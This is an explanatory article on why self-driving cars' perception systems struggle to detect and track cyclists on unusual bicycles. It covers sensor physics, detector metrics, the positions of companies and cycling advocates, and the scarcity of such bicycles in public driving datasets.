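# How self-driving cars fail to perceive cyclists: unusual bicycles, riders beside the car, and what tests can show

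## How a self-driving car detects and tracks a cyclist

Self-driving cars detect cyclists using cameras, lidar (which times the reflections of laser pulses), radar (which does much the same with radio waves), and software trained on labelled examples of road users. The software also has to locate the cyclist in three dimensions, work out their speed and direction, and estimate where they will be a few seconds later, early enough for the car to slow down or steer away.

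Bicycles have long had a reputation for being hard to detect. In 2017, Fairley's *The Self-Driving Car's Bicycle Problem* quoted the Berkeley research engineer Steven Shladover, who called them "probably the most difficult detection problem that autonomous vehicle systems face". Nuno Vasconcelos, a computer vision researcher, told Fairley that bicycles are harder to detect than cars because they have much less mass, come in more shapes and colours, and often have things hanging off them. Detectors have improved a great deal since then, but bicycles' thin shape still makes them difficult to detect. Unusual bicycles, meaning cycles whose shape differs from that of an upright two-wheeler for one rider, add a second difficulty because few of them appear in the training data.

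### Three kinds of car

Software that detects cyclists runs in three quite different kinds of car, and a failure means something different in each.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when it predicts a collision. A human does all the driving, so if AEB misses a cyclist, the driver may still avoid the collision. In 2013, according to Fairley, Volvo sold the first AEB system that responded to cyclists, which used camera and radar data.

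Supervised driver assistance, such as the Full Self-Driving system Tesla sells to private owners, steers and controls speed for long stretches, but a human has to watch the road throughout and correct mistakes. In a driverless car, nobody is responsible for watching the road, so other parts of the car's software have to correct any mistakes. Waymo's robotaxi service is the best-known example.

SAE International, an engineering society, numbers these arrangements from Level 0 to Level 5. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is Level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment. Level 1 systems continuously help with either steering or speed, and Level 2 systems help with both while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a human must take over on request. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, needs no human driver within a defined area or set of conditions.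 Level 5 would remove those limits.

Cars also differ in their sensors, and a car's level of automation doesn't determine which ones it has. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla used only cameras for both Full Self-Driving and its robotaxi service. Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar.

### What the sensors get from a bicycle

Suppose a cyclist on an ordinary upright bicycle rides out of a side street at 5 metres per second (18 km/h), 10 metres from the path of a self-driving car. The car is 20 metres from the point where their paths cross and is travelling at 10 metres per second. If neither changes speed or direction, they will collide in two seconds.

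The cameras supply the most detail, such as the round wheels, the colour of the cyclist's jacket, and her posture. But they need light and a clean lens, and a flat image doesn't directly measure distance. Software has to infer distance from apparent size, position in the picture, motion, or comparison with another sensor.

Lidar measures distance directly. Each pulse that hits something and comes back gives one point in space, and the points together form a rough three-dimensional outline. Many pulses miss a bicycle, though. Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, tested sensors whose pulses are 0.1 to 0.4 degrees apart horizontally. At 20 metres the gap is roughly 3.5 to 14 centimetres, so pulses can pass on either side of a frame tube, and many more go through the wheels. Most of the pulses that return have hit the rider's body.

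Cui and colleagues mounted four lidars, one at a time, on a roadside bracket and recorded a car, an SUV, an e-bike and a bicycle going past at 10 km/h. With the best sensor, the bicycle at about 20 metres returned roughly as many points as the car or SUV at about 40 metres. Because the pulses spread apart both sideways and vertically, the number that hit an object falls roughly with the square of its distance, so a bicycle returns about a quarter as many points as a car at the same distance. The exact ratio may differ for a sensor on a car's roof, but a bicycle would still return fewer points than a car. In *nuScenes* (2019), a dataset recorded from moving cars, the boxes around cars also contain more lidar points than those around bicycles and pedestrians.

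Cui and colleagues found that an object with fewer than about 40 lidar points generally looked like a loose moving cluster, and their annotators could not determine its position and orientation from a single frame. With the cheapest sensor, which has 16 beams, even the car returned fewer than 40 points beyond about 20 metres. Darkness made almost no difference to the point counts for cars and SUVs. The team recorded bicycles only by day, but lidar supplies its own light and there is no obvious reason the result would differ for bicycles.

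Radar copes best with fog, rain and darkness, and it measures speed directly from the shift in frequency of the returning wave. But bicycles reflect radar poorly. Ghasemi, Hester and Eid (2026), in *A Metalens-based Bicycle Safety Reflector for Autonomous Vehicle Radars*, explain that round metal tubes scatter the wave in many directions and send little of it back. They placed a bicycle about 20 metres from an automotive radar, with its side facing the sensor, and its return barely stood out from the background. Adding a small reflector to the bicycle raised the peak return by a factor of about 110. They mention no rider, whose body would add something to the return. Even so, Stolz, Schubert and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Target Reflection Point Model of Cyclists for Automotive Radar*, cite measurements in which the return from a cyclist is about 10 decibels (a factor of ten) weaker from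 the side than from the front, although a camera sees the most of a bicycle from the side.

Unlike a parked car or a signpost, a cyclist has moving parts that radar can detect. The speed of a point on the rim of a rolling wheel varies from zero, where it touches the road, to twice the speed of the bicycle, at the top. The pedals move alternately faster and slower than the bicycle. Stolz and colleagues measured both effects on a cyclist riding straight away from the radar, and detected the pedals across the full range they tested but the wheels only nearby. In *Automated Ground Truth Estimation For Automotive Radar Tracking Applications* (2019), a cyclist's radar detections form two peaks at the wheels, with a faint trace of legs and pedals between them. This pattern is longest in the direction of travel, while a pedestrian's detections form a rounder blob.

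There is a catch for crossing cyclists. Radar measures only the part of the motion that lies along the line between sensor and object:

v_radar = v × cos θ

where v is the cyclist's speed and θ is the angle between her direction of travel and the line to the car. For the cyclist in the side street cos θ is about 0.45, so after the software subtracts the car's own motion, her 5 metres per second registers as about 2.2. At exactly 90 degrees it would register as zero. The wheels and pedals turn in the plane of the bicycle, so their telltale speeds shrink along with it.

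Cameras, radar and lidar have different weaknesses, which is the argument for carrying all three. In its February description of its sixth-generation hardware, Waymo (2026) lists 17-megapixel cameras, a radar that tracks the distance, velocity and size of objects in all weather, and extra short-range lidars for vulnerable road users (people with no vehicle body around them) close to the car.

### From a detection to the brakes

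The detector is the software that turns all this into objects. It is a neural network, and for each object it finds it puts out a box, a class and a confidence score. A three-dimensional box takes seven numbers: three for the position of its centre, three for length, width and height, and one for heading, the direction the object faces. The class comes from a fixed list such as car, pedestrian or cyclist. Engineers set a threshold on the confidence score, and the software drops whatever falls below it. A low threshold lets in phantom cyclists, for whom the car brakes without cause. A high one throws away real ones. (Class-agnostic detection, which finds that something occupies a space without deciding what it is, avoids the fixed list.)

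A bicycle's heading is harder to estimate than a car's. Fairley reports that Deep3DBox, a leading camera-only research detector of the time, detected 89 percent of cars and 74 percent of bicycles on a standard benchmark. It correctly estimated the heading of over 88 percent of the cars but only 59 percent of the bicycles. These figures are old, and commercial systems already did better then, with more data and more sensors. But the drop between detecting bicycles and estimating their heading matters, because a car that gets the heading wrong by 180 degrees predicts that a cyclist will leave the road when she is about to enter it.

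To estimate motion from camera or lidar data, the software links detections from successive frames into a track. A typical tracker uses the object's last known position and speed to predict where it will be in the next frame, looks for a detection near that spot, and moves its estimate part of the way towards that detection. If it finds no detection, it continues the track at the old speed for a short time before deleting it.

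The smoothing is necessary because small errors in the box's position cause large errors in speed. At ten frames a second, the cyclist moves half a metre between frames, so a 0.2-metre error in how far the box has moved makes a speed calculated from those two frames wrong by 2 metres per second, or 40 percent. Position errors of that size are common. When Cui and colleagues compared hand-corrected boxes drawn around the same car from different lidars, the centres were typically 0.18 metres apart. The tracker therefore needs several frames to estimate speed reliably, and it has to start again if it loses the cyclist.

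The system then predicts where the cyclist will go. The simplest forecast extends the current speed and heading in a straight line, which for this cyclist leads to a collision. Real systems use trained networks that output several possible paths. These networks take the object's class as an input, since cyclists and cars turn and stop differently. Cyclists are hard to predict even when the detector has made no errors. Waymo's *Beyond the bike lane* describes them riding between lanes and against traffic, or walking beside the bicycle one moment and riding at 30 miles per hour the next.

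Finally, the car chooses a path and a speed. Braking at 6 metres per second squared from 10 metres per second takes about 8.3 metres (10² ÷ 12). If the software and brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 5 metres, so it needs about 13 of the 20 metres available to stop. At 10 metres per second, it would cover the remaining distance in about two-thirds of a second, so if the detector finds the cyclist a second late, braking alone can't stop the car short of her path.

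Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how a robotaxi in service processes sensor data. One network combines camera, lidar and radar data over time to detect objects. Another predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car, and a separate layer of onboard software checks those paths. Waymo also runs a vision-language model, a larger network with broad general knowledge, to interpret rare scenes, which could include an unusual bicycle. However, Waymo (2026) wrote in August that such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own, so the car has to rely on the faster sensor network to detect a recumbent bicycle two seconds away.

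### Unusual bicycles in a sensor's terms

*Characteristics of Emerging Road Users and Their Safety* (2004), a survey by the US Federal Highway Administration, describes the machines that people were riding on American paths and roads. Two Corada web pages, *Length* and *Eye Height*, reproduce its measurements and give average sizes. The survey has no figures for cargo bikes or tandems, so the lengths given below for those come from Turvec, a supplier of cycle parking.

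| Type | Length | Rider's eye height | Wheels | Rider and posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright bicycle (139 measured) | 168 cm | 157 cm | 2 | One, upright, legs below |
| Recumbent (6 measured) | 190 cm | 126 cm | 2, or 3 as a tricycle | One, reclined, pedals well ahead of the seat |
| Handcycle (32 measured) | 181 cm | 96 cm | Usually 3 | One, low, arms turn the cranks |
| Adult tricycle (2 measured) | 163 cm | 157 cm | 3 | One, upright |
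| Bicycle with trailer (4 measured) | 290 cm | 160 cm | 3 or 4 | One, upright, often with children low behind |
| Cargo bike | 200–220 cm | no figure | 2 or 3 | One, upright, load usually in front |
| Tandem | 250 cm | no figure | 2 | Two, one behind the other |

Several of these samples are tiny, so the averages are only a guide, but the differences are large. A handcyclist's eyes are about 60 centimetres lower than an upright rider's, low enough for a parked car to hide the whole handcycle. Recumbent riders have the same problem, and FHWA notes that many fly a tall flag. A trailer adds about 1.2 metres behind the rear wheel, close to the ground. Some tandems seat the riders side by side, and Wheels for Wellbeing's *Guide to LTN1/20*, which explains the British standard for cycle routes, gives 1.2 metres as the width that routes must allow for them.

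The velomobile differs most from an ordinary bicycle. It is a recumbent, usually with three wheels, inside a streamlined shell that covers the legs and drivetrain and sometimes the rider's head. Lidar should get more points from the shell than from an open frame, so a velomobile may be easier to detect than an open recumbent but harder to classify. The shell also covers the pedalling legs, whose motion helps radar pick out a cyclist. Handcycle riders don't pedal with their legs, so that motion is absent.

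Waymo says its cars have encountered tandems, recumbents, velomobiles, a unicycle and an "octo-bike", and that they need to recognize all such types. It gives no figures for how often the cars recognize them.

### Five ways to fail

Errors can enter at each stage, and the remedies differ.

- Missed detection: a handcyclist comes out from behind a parked car and the detector reports nothing.
- Misclassification: the detector finds a velomobile and labels it a car.
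- Wrong box or heading: the box fits the bicycle and leaves out the child trailer behind it.
- Broken track: a cyclist passes behind a van, and the software starts a new track on the far side with no record of her speed.
- Wrong prediction: the software has a cyclist's position and speed right but expects her to ride straight on, and she swings out around an opening car door.

One error often causes another. Some trackers link detections from frame to frame only if they have the same class label. If the detector labels someone on a recumbent bicycle a cyclist in some frames and a pedestrian in others, such a tracker can lose the rider each time the label changes, even though the detector found the rider in every frame.

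### Recall and average precision

Most of the published evidence on detectors is reported as two scores, recall and precision. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) defines recall as the proportion of actual positives that a system correctly identifies, which here means the proportion of the cyclists present that it detects. Precision is the proportion of its detections that are correct. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision, so researchers also report average precision (AP), which combines the two over all thresholds.

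Take a set of images with five cyclists in them. The detector makes six reports, in order of confidence:

| Report | Confidence | Correct? | Recall so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1/5 = 20% | 1/1 = 100% |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 2/5 = 40% | 2/2 = 100% |
| 3 | 0.80 | no (a signpost) | 40% | 2/3 = 67% |
| 4 | 0.60 | yes | 3/5 = 60% | 3/4 = 75% |
| 5 | 0.40 | no (a pushchair) | 60% | 3/5 = 60% |
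| 6 | 0.30 | yes | 4/5 = 80% | 4/6 = 67% |

With the threshold at 0.5, recall is 60 percent and precision is 75 percent. AP averages the precision at each correct report over all five cyclists, counting zero for the one the detector never found, which gives (100 + 100 + 75 + 67 + 0) ÷ 5, or about 68. Benchmarks differ in the details of this calculation.

Many benchmarks count a detection as correct only if the reported box overlaps the true one by some minimum, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The choice of minimum matters more for bicycles than for cars because bicycles are narrower, so the same position error reduces their overlap more. A box placed 0.2 metres too far to one side still overlaps by 80 percent for a car 1.8 metres wide, but by only 50 percent for a bicycle 0.6 metres wide. A benchmark that requires more than 50 percent overlap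 would count that cyclist as missed, even though the system detected them.

Neither score shows much about how well a detector finds rare types of bicycle. If a test set has 1,000 cyclists, ten of them on recumbents, and the detector finds 950 of the upright riders but none of the recumbent riders, its recall is 95 percent. Finding all ten recumbent riders as well would raise its recall only to 96 percent.

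The scores also usually describe single frames, whereas a car gets many frames a second. Misses on an unfamiliar shape aren't independent, because whatever made the detector miss a recumbent bicycle in one frame is still there a tenth of a second later. If misses were independent, a detector with 70 percent recall would miss the same cyclist in five consecutive frames only about once in 400 times (0.3⁵), and a tracker could fill the gaps.

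## Five views of the problem and where they disagree

Developers, cycling groups and bicycle makers disagree about how to keep self-driving cars from overlooking unusual bicycles. Some want more varied bicycles in the training data. Some engineers think a car can avoid a rider without identifying the type of bicycle. Waymo says its robotaxis already recognize unusual bicycles, but cycling groups want someone outside the company to check. Part of the bicycle industry would rather put radio transmitters on the bicycles.

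Some organisations hold more than one of these positions. The League of American Bicyclists, a national advocacy group, helped write guidelines on training data, partners with Waymo, and lobbies for compulsory tests. Aurora, which builds driverless trucks, trains its software on labelled cyclists, and the software also tracks objects it can't label.

### More varied bicycles in the training data

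If nearly all the labelled cyclists in a detector's training data ride upright bicycles, the detector may give a recumbent a confidence score below the threshold. On this view, the problem is that the developer trained the network on too few recumbents, not that they are inherently hard to detect.

In December 2021 the League and Argo AI, a self-driving developer that closed the following year, published six guidelines for how automated cars should treat cyclists. Butcher (2021) set them out in *Argo AI releases guidelines for autonomous vehicle interactions with cyclists*. In short, a developer should:

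1. Make cyclists a distinct object class, separate from pedestrians and scooter riders, and label a diverse set of bicycle images.
2. Expect typical cyclist behaviour, such as riding between lanes, walking the bicycle or swerving around an opening car door, and forecast several possible paths with a model made for cyclists.
3. Map bike lanes and local cycling laws, including the rule in some US states that lets cyclists treat a red light as a stop sign.
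4. Drive in a consistent and understandable way, pass only when the car can keep a safe margin for the whole manoeuvre, and stay far enough back to brake if the cyclist falls.
5. Slow down when the cyclist's intent, direction or speed is uncertain, and leave more room where possible.
6. Test cyclist scenarios continuously, both virtually and physically. The Robot Report adds that real-world tests should confirm that the car behaves as it did in simulation.

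The first guideline is the most relevant to unusual bicycles. Argo and the League wanted software to account for recumbents, bicycles with trailers, electric bicycles and unicycles, and to detect cyclists from many viewpoints and at many speeds. The separate cyclist class also matters for the second guideline, because the software can apply a cyclist-specific forecast only to something it has labelled a cyclist.

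A separate class for cyclists doesn't by itself help a network detect rare shapes, though, since the network can score well on cyclists overall while missing recumbents. Detecting them depends on the varied images. Argo and the League didn't say how many of these a developer needs or what recall the network should reach on each type, so a company with ten pictures of recumbents could claim to comply.

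The guidelines were also voluntary. The League of American Bicyclists' *Autonomous Vehicle-Cyclist Interaction Guidelines* (2023) presents six guidelines and describes how Cruise, then a robotaxi company, endorsed and met them. The guidelines set no recall target, so "met" could mean little more than that Cruise had a cyclist class trained on some variety of bicycles.

### Avoiding an object without naming it

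Aurora's engineers start from the problem that the list of rare objects never ends. A developer can add recumbents and then velomobiles to the training data, but a car can still encounter something that isn't in the data, such as a homemade tricycle with a sofa on the back.

*Perception at Aurora* (Aurora, 2021) describes software designed to account for every sensor measurement. The software first assigns measurements to things it has learned to recognize, including vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, the fixed surroundings and nuisances such as exhaust clouds. It then groups whatever remains into generic objects. If a generic object moves, the software tracks it and predicts its path "without knowing what it is", and the truck can slow down or stop.

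The argument fits the cyclist in the side street quite well, because the software can predict a collision from her position and velocity. A velomobile's shell reflects laser pulses whether or not the network was trained on pictures of one.

Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) reports that one of the company's trucks came upon a charred trailer partly blocking its lane outside El Paso. The system had never encountered such an object in training, but it identified it as an obstacle and the truck drove around it.

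But a truck can't brake for everything. Aurora's software therefore gives each unexplained object an avoidance score, based on its size, estimated material and motion, so that the truck avoids a cinder block but not a plastic bag. The software learns this score from data, so part of the training problem returns. A distant handcycle may return only a handful of lidar points, and the software has to judge from those whether to avoid it. Aurora's published examples include a table, a tumbleweed, a box and a trailer, but no unrecognized cyclist. They also come mostly from highways, where a truck has less reason to pass within a metre or two of a bicycle than a robotaxi does in a city.

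Zoox, a robotaxi company, applies a related idea in city traffic. The Next Web (2026) reported that Zoox's cars have a separate collision checker, which runs its own perception and can veto a path the main system has planned. A Zoox job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, describes the collision avoidance software as a combination of deep learning and "geometric, interpretable algorithms". Geometric methods work from the position and shape of whatever the sensors measure, so a shortage of labelled recumbents should affect them less. However, the software deals with imminent collisions, so it has little time to act.

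Three weeks before Zoox published its account of the system, it recalled all 105 of its robotaxis because one had failed to detect heavy smoke and had driven into an active fire scene in Las Vegas. This is weak evidence about cyclists, because smoke, unlike a bicycle, isn't solid, but it does show that a second perception system doesn't cover every gap in the first.

Researchers at Waabi, another self-driving company, have gone further and removed the labels from the learning step. In *UnO*, Casas, Agro and colleagues (2024) trained a research model to forecast which parts of the space around a car will be occupied. The model learns from lidar data. The space a pulse crosses before it reflects must be empty, and the point where it reflects marks a surface. Their reason, much like Aurora's, was that people can label only a limited set of categories, which don't cover everything on the road.

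### Waymo's case that its cars already cope

Waymo's *Safely sharing the road with cyclists* (2016), written when the company was still part of Google, said that its cars recognized cyclists as a distinct kind of road user. Waymo was more specific in *National Safety Month*, a set of questions and answers from the COVID-19 pandemic. One question is whether an autonomous vehicle can detect someone on a tandem or a bicycle with a child seat. Waymo answers "Yes!" and explains that the technology learns from the variations it has encountered, including unicycles.

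*Beyond the bike lane* is more careful. It has photographs of the unusual bicycles that Waymo's cars have encountered, but Waymo states only a requirement, that its system "needs to be able to recognize" them.

The best argument for Waymo's position is the scale of its experience. Most human drivers have rarely, if ever, encountered a velomobile. Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads when it wrote the questions and answers, and it installs improved software across the whole fleet, so an encounter in San Francisco can improve a car in Phoenix. The cars' sensors also cover every direction at once and don't get distracted. Waymo also points to its crash record, though its figure of 82 percent fewer injury crashes combines cyclists with motorcyclists.

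The evidence it has offered about unusual bicycles is much weaker. The photographs show that these machines were near the cars, but not that the detector found them in time or classified them correctly. They are also a biased sample, since staff searching the records for interesting bicycles will most easily find the ones the software detected.

Waymo also says it has run more than 20,000 scenarios on its private track, many of them with cyclists, and that it varies recorded scenes in simulation by adding riders or speeding them up. One simulated cyclist covered 100 metres in two seconds, which is 180 km/h. In Phoenix, a cyclist on the pavement fell into the road in front of a Waymo car, and the human specialist on board took over and stopped it. When engineers re-ran the event in simulation, they concluded that the car would have responded safely by itself. The simulation is a useful check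 on one rare event, but Waymo doesn't describe the bicycle as unusual, and none of these accounts includes a detection rate for any type of bicycle.

Waymo is still working on how its cars interpret riders. In November, road.cc's *New patent enables driverless taxis to brake or swerve* (2026) reported on a Waymo patent filing for software that uses body posture to identify a falling pedestrian or cyclist. The filing doesn't show that the cars use this method. The software would also have to distinguish a fall from the normal posture of recumbent riders, who lie back with their legs in front of them.

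Several cycling groups have praised Waymo, usually in articles that Waymo published. In *Advocacy Meets Innovation*, Waymo's announcement of its partnership with the League, the League's deputy director, Caron Whitaker, recalls that the car's display showed cyclists she couldn't see from the passenger seat. Her account is some evidence that the cars detect riders whom people miss. But a passenger is unlikely to notice when the car misses a cyclist she can't see either.

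Some of the praise comes from groups with ties to Waymo through sponsorship or joint events. Waymo sponsored the Silicon Valley Bike Summit, and in Waymo's *Micromobility is big* the director of the Silicon Valley Bicycle Coalition welcomes the company's "emphasis on safety for all road users". Waymo also organized a 12-mile demonstration ride between Tempe and Phoenix with the local groups 3 Feet Please and the Tempe Bicycle Action Group, in which more than two dozen cyclists rode a similar route alongside a Waymo car. Waymo's *Collective mobility* profiles an advocate from BikeLA, who describes goals that the two organizations share. The advocates' goodwill doesn't measure how well the cars perceive cyclists, and a group that takes sponsorship has a reason to be polite. These ties don't make the advocates insincere, though, and a company that wants to learn about cyclists should talk to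 them.

### Detection tests that the companies don't control

The League has partnered with Waymo but still asks for regulation. Its policy director, Ken McLeod, wrote in CleanTechnica's *House Hearing on Motor Vehicle Safety* (2025) that the League wants US law to require a "vision test", with minimum standards for detecting, identifying and responding to vulnerable road users. The Association of Pedestrian and Bicycle Professionals backs the idea in *Automated Driving Systems* (2023). McLeod also argued for a high legal baseline in Waymo's article about the partnership, and Waymo has endorsed the League's efforts. Waymo may have little to lose from a strict test, since its competitors would find it harder to pass if Waymo's cars are as good as it says.

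The California Bicycle Coalition (CalBike), one of the groups Waymo says it consults, wants regulators to turn the League's principles into rules and to demand proof from any company that markets a car as "self-driving", including companies that sell driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla. It says a company should have to show that its car can handle situations such as a rider in glare, a rider passing a parked van and a weaving child. It also wants companies to publish their test scenarios, their pass and fail rates, and anonymized footage.

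In *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe*, Jim Densham of the British charity Cycling UK asked how Waymo's cars would respond to a disabled person riding a handcycle. He said research on cyclists' safety around Waymo's cars was limited, and argued that companies should have to show that their cars detect cyclists "every time" before carrying passengers in London. No detector could literally meet that standard, so a workable test has to set a pass mark below 100 percent.

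The companies partly agree that averages have weaknesses. In CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), Zoox accepts that a measure built from the severity and likelihood of crashes doesn't adequately cover rare situations. It therefore keeps a separate set of rare collision-avoidance scenarios, in which its robotaxi must do at least as well in simulation as a nominal human driver. But Zoox chose the scenarios and judged the results itself. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) points out that the framework rests on the company's own methods and assumptions, although publishing it lets outsiders examine it.

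Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) covers an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found fewer crashes for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. But the cars could have a low overall crash rate and still detect handcycles poorly, because they encounter so few of them.

The groups and the industry may be closer on the law than this suggests. According to McLeod, the trade association for automated vehicles supports federal tests of "detection and response" to vulnerable road users, and he expects to disagree with it mainly about timing. But the League's wording also includes *identifying* the road user. A car that braked correctly for a recumbent but tracked it as a generic object would pass a test of detection and response and might fail the League's.

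### Bicycles that announce themselves

Anthony Rowe of Carnegie Mellon University built a bicycle fitted with instruments. MPR News' *Bikes may have to talk to self-driving cars for safety's sake* (2017) reports that he wanted bicycles to send information to nearby cars to avoid collisions. Industry has since taken up the idea. According to AutoVision News, the Coalition for Cyclist Safety began with 19 members, including Audi, Trek, Shimano and Bosch's e-bike division, and promotes a radio standard that lets vehicles, bicycles and roadside equipment exchange messages.

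The best argument for V2X connectivity concerns cyclists whom no sensor on the car can detect. Murata's *Bringing V2X Connectivity to Micromobility* describes a rider hidden by a building or a parked vehicle until she is in the car's path. Neither more training images nor class-agnostic detection can help while the sensors have no view of her. A radio signal could also identify a handcycle as easily as an upright bicycle, because it doesn't depend on the bicycle's shape. Murata sells electronic components, so it has a commercial interest in V2X, but it is right that buildings and parked vehicles can hide riders from a car's sensors.

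Audi's version is aimed at human drivers first. Cycling Weekly's *Could this technology be the answer to less car-bike conflict?* describes a system that puts alerts on the dashboard. Audi's Anupam Malhotra argues in the article that saving one cyclist's life would justify it. That is a reason to assist human drivers, but not necessarily a reason for a driverless car to depend on such signals.

Many cyclists object that the plan makes them responsible for a danger that cars create. The day after the MPR report, Streetsblog NYC's *Self-Driving Cars Should Accommodate People, Not the Other Way Around* (2017) warned of streets where people could be safe only if "wired up". The dispute intensified in March 2018, days after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Manuel Marsilio, who ran the European bicycle industry's confederation, told a journalist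 he could imagine sensors becoming mandatory for cyclists. Streetsblog USA's *Wear a Sensor Everywhere Just to Stay Alive* (2018) replied that anyone who forgot the device or couldn't afford one would be "marked for death". It cited the National Association of City Transportation Officials, which holds that automated cars must operate safely without external sensors.

The Register's *Slap visibility beacons on bikes so they can chat to auto autos* (2018) also raises a privacy objection, noting that regulators and councils could use connected-vehicle networks to follow people's journeys. It contrasts the trade body's proposal with Cycling UK's position that developers who make errors should face prosecution.

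These objections apply most strongly to a compulsory device, or to a car that takes less care around riders without one, and less to a voluntary extra on a car that already detects cyclists well. The League of Michigan Bicyclists' *B2V Tech* (2022) describes a roadside sign, nicknamed "Mr. Blinky", that used cameras and lidar to detect people nearby. Similar equipment could send the warning to cars on riders' behalf, which would spare them most of the burden. Whoever runs the street would then pay for the equipment, and riders would benefit only at junctions that have it.

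### The questions that divide them

Much of the argument depends on whether detectors do worse on rare types of bicycle, and by how much. The guidelines presuppose that they can, while Waymo's "Yes!" implies that the problem is solved. A fair test would compare a recumbent and an upright bicycle at the same distance and angle and in the same light. Recumbents are low as well as rare, and the two causes call for different remedies. If adding labelled recumbents to the training data closes the gap, the training data was the cause. If a gap remains after plenty of examples, the sensors may be picking up too little of the bicycle.

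Whether a car needs to classify a cyclist correctly probably depends on the situation. It can brake for a crossing cyclist without identifying her as one. But if it classifies her as a generic moving object, it is less likely to predict that she will swing out around a car door, and it may pass her too closely. Waymo says its cars give cyclists at least three feet when passing, but the software can apply that rule only once it has identified a cyclist.

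Cyclists beside the car are also hard to detect because even an ordinary bicycle may be only partly in view. Waymo says its cars can tell when a cyclist is approaching from behind or alongside, but again doesn't say how often they succeed. Training on more pictures of whole recumbents would do little to help when only a wheel and one leg are in the camera's view. Class-agnostic detection might work better, because the car should not turn into a solid object beside it, whether or not it can identify the object.

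People also disagree about which tests could settle these questions. Scores on public datasets can be compared by bicycle type, but they are for research models. Track tests measure how a complete car responds, usually to a few standard targets. Simulations can include any number of velomobiles, provided the simulated sensor data is realistic enough. Records from real roads contain few unusual bicycles. The companies could answer some of these questions sooner by publishing recall for each type of bicycle at set distances, including for riders beside the car.

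## Why unusual bicycles are scarce in training data

Public driving datasets contain few cyclists of any kind, and none of the best-known ones counts recumbents, tandems or cargo bikes separately. Unusual bicycles are scarce because few people ride them and because developers have recorded most of their public data in cities with little cycling. Labelling rules then merge unusual bicycles with ordinary ones or leave them out.

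To make a dataset, developers record sensor data, usually from a car, and annotators draw a box around each object and assign it a class. Researchers train detectors on part of the data and test them on the rest. An object gets a new box in every labelled frame, so thousands of bicycle boxes may come from only a few hundred bicycles.

### How many cyclists the datasets contain

*nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes KITTI, released in 2012, as the first large dataset to combine several kinds of sensor with three-dimensional boxes. Three larger datasets followed: nuScenes from nuTonomy (now the robotaxi company Motional), Waymo Open, and Argoverse 2 from Argo AI. The table also includes two datasets from cities with more cycling. View-of-Delft comes from the Netherlands. Rasch and Pai recorded the other in Gothenburg, Sweden, while riding and walking, and describe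 it in *MicroVision* (2026).

| Dataset | Recorded in | Classes | All boxes | Cyclists or bicycles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | 8 | 80,000 or 200,000 | no figure | no figure |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 23 | 1,166,187 | 11,859 bicycles, ridden or not | 1.0% |
| Waymo Open | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 4 | about 12 million | 67,000 cyclists | 0.6% |
| Argoverse 2 | Six US cities | 30 | about 75 per frame | no figure | no figure |
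| View-of-Delft | Delft | 13 | 123,000 | 10,800 cyclists | 9% |
| MicroVision | Gothenburg | 5 | 34,866 | 4,772 cyclists, 4,289 bicycles without riders | 14% and 12% |

The nuScenes counts come from *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card that reproduces the developers' table and covers 1.17 million of the 1.4 million boxes. The Waymo figures come from *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019). KITTI has two totals because that paper lists 80,000 boxes for it and *nuScenes* lists 200,000. For View-of-Delft, Simons's master's thesis, *SenseBike Dataset* (2024), gives 10,800 cyclists in the text but 36,000 bicycles (29 percent) in a table. The larger number may include parked bicycles.

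Parked bicycles also inflate the nuScenes count. Its annotators marked whether each bicycle or motorcycle had a rider, and only 30 percent had one. Even if all those riders were on bicycles, ridden bicycles would make up about 0.6 percent of the boxes, roughly the same share as in Waymo Open.

Waymo Open's 67,000 cyclist boxes represent far fewer individual cyclists, since they belong to only 620 tracks, compared with 60,000 tracks for vehicles. If one cyclist in a hundred rode an unusual bicycle, the whole dataset would contain about six of them, and perhaps four or five would be available for training because Waymo reserves some scenes for testing. Those might be one recumbent, one tandem and a couple of cargo bikes, with no velomobile.

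Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) designed *Argoverse 2* so that researchers could test detectors on rare objects such as wheelchairs and pushchairs. They lengthened the class list and made sure that 26 of the 30 classes had at least 6,000 boxes. But annotators labelled ten frames a second in 15-second scenes, so an object that stays in view throughout gets 150 boxes, and a class could reach 6,000 with as few as 40 objects.

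### From the road to the recording

None of these papers measures how common unusual bicycles are on the road. The best evidence is indirect. Rasch and Pai recorded in Gothenburg over a whole year and still found large cargo cycles too rare to label. Cargo bikes are probably among the more common unusual types in a European city, so velomobiles and handcycles may well be rarer.

The number of cyclists in a dataset depends heavily on the city where it was recorded. Simons attributes the lack of cyclists in well-known lidar datasets to recording in cities where few people cycle, and View-of-Delft has about 15 times the share of cyclists that Waymo Open has. Wilson and colleagues report a similar difference for motorcycles and mopeds, which are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in wintertime Detroit. A developer that tests its cars in Phoenix will collect few examples of cargo bikes, however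 carefully it labels them.

Developers could in principle reduce this scarcity when they choose which recorded scenes to publish. The nuTonomy team selected 1,000 scenes by hand from about 15 hours of driving and favoured those with rare classes, such as ambulances and animals. For nuImages, a later set of 93,000 camera images, the team chose about three-quarters because an existing detector was uncertain about them. Fong and colleagues say this search concentrated on "rare classes like bicycles", which suggests that the team considered even ordinary bicycles rare.

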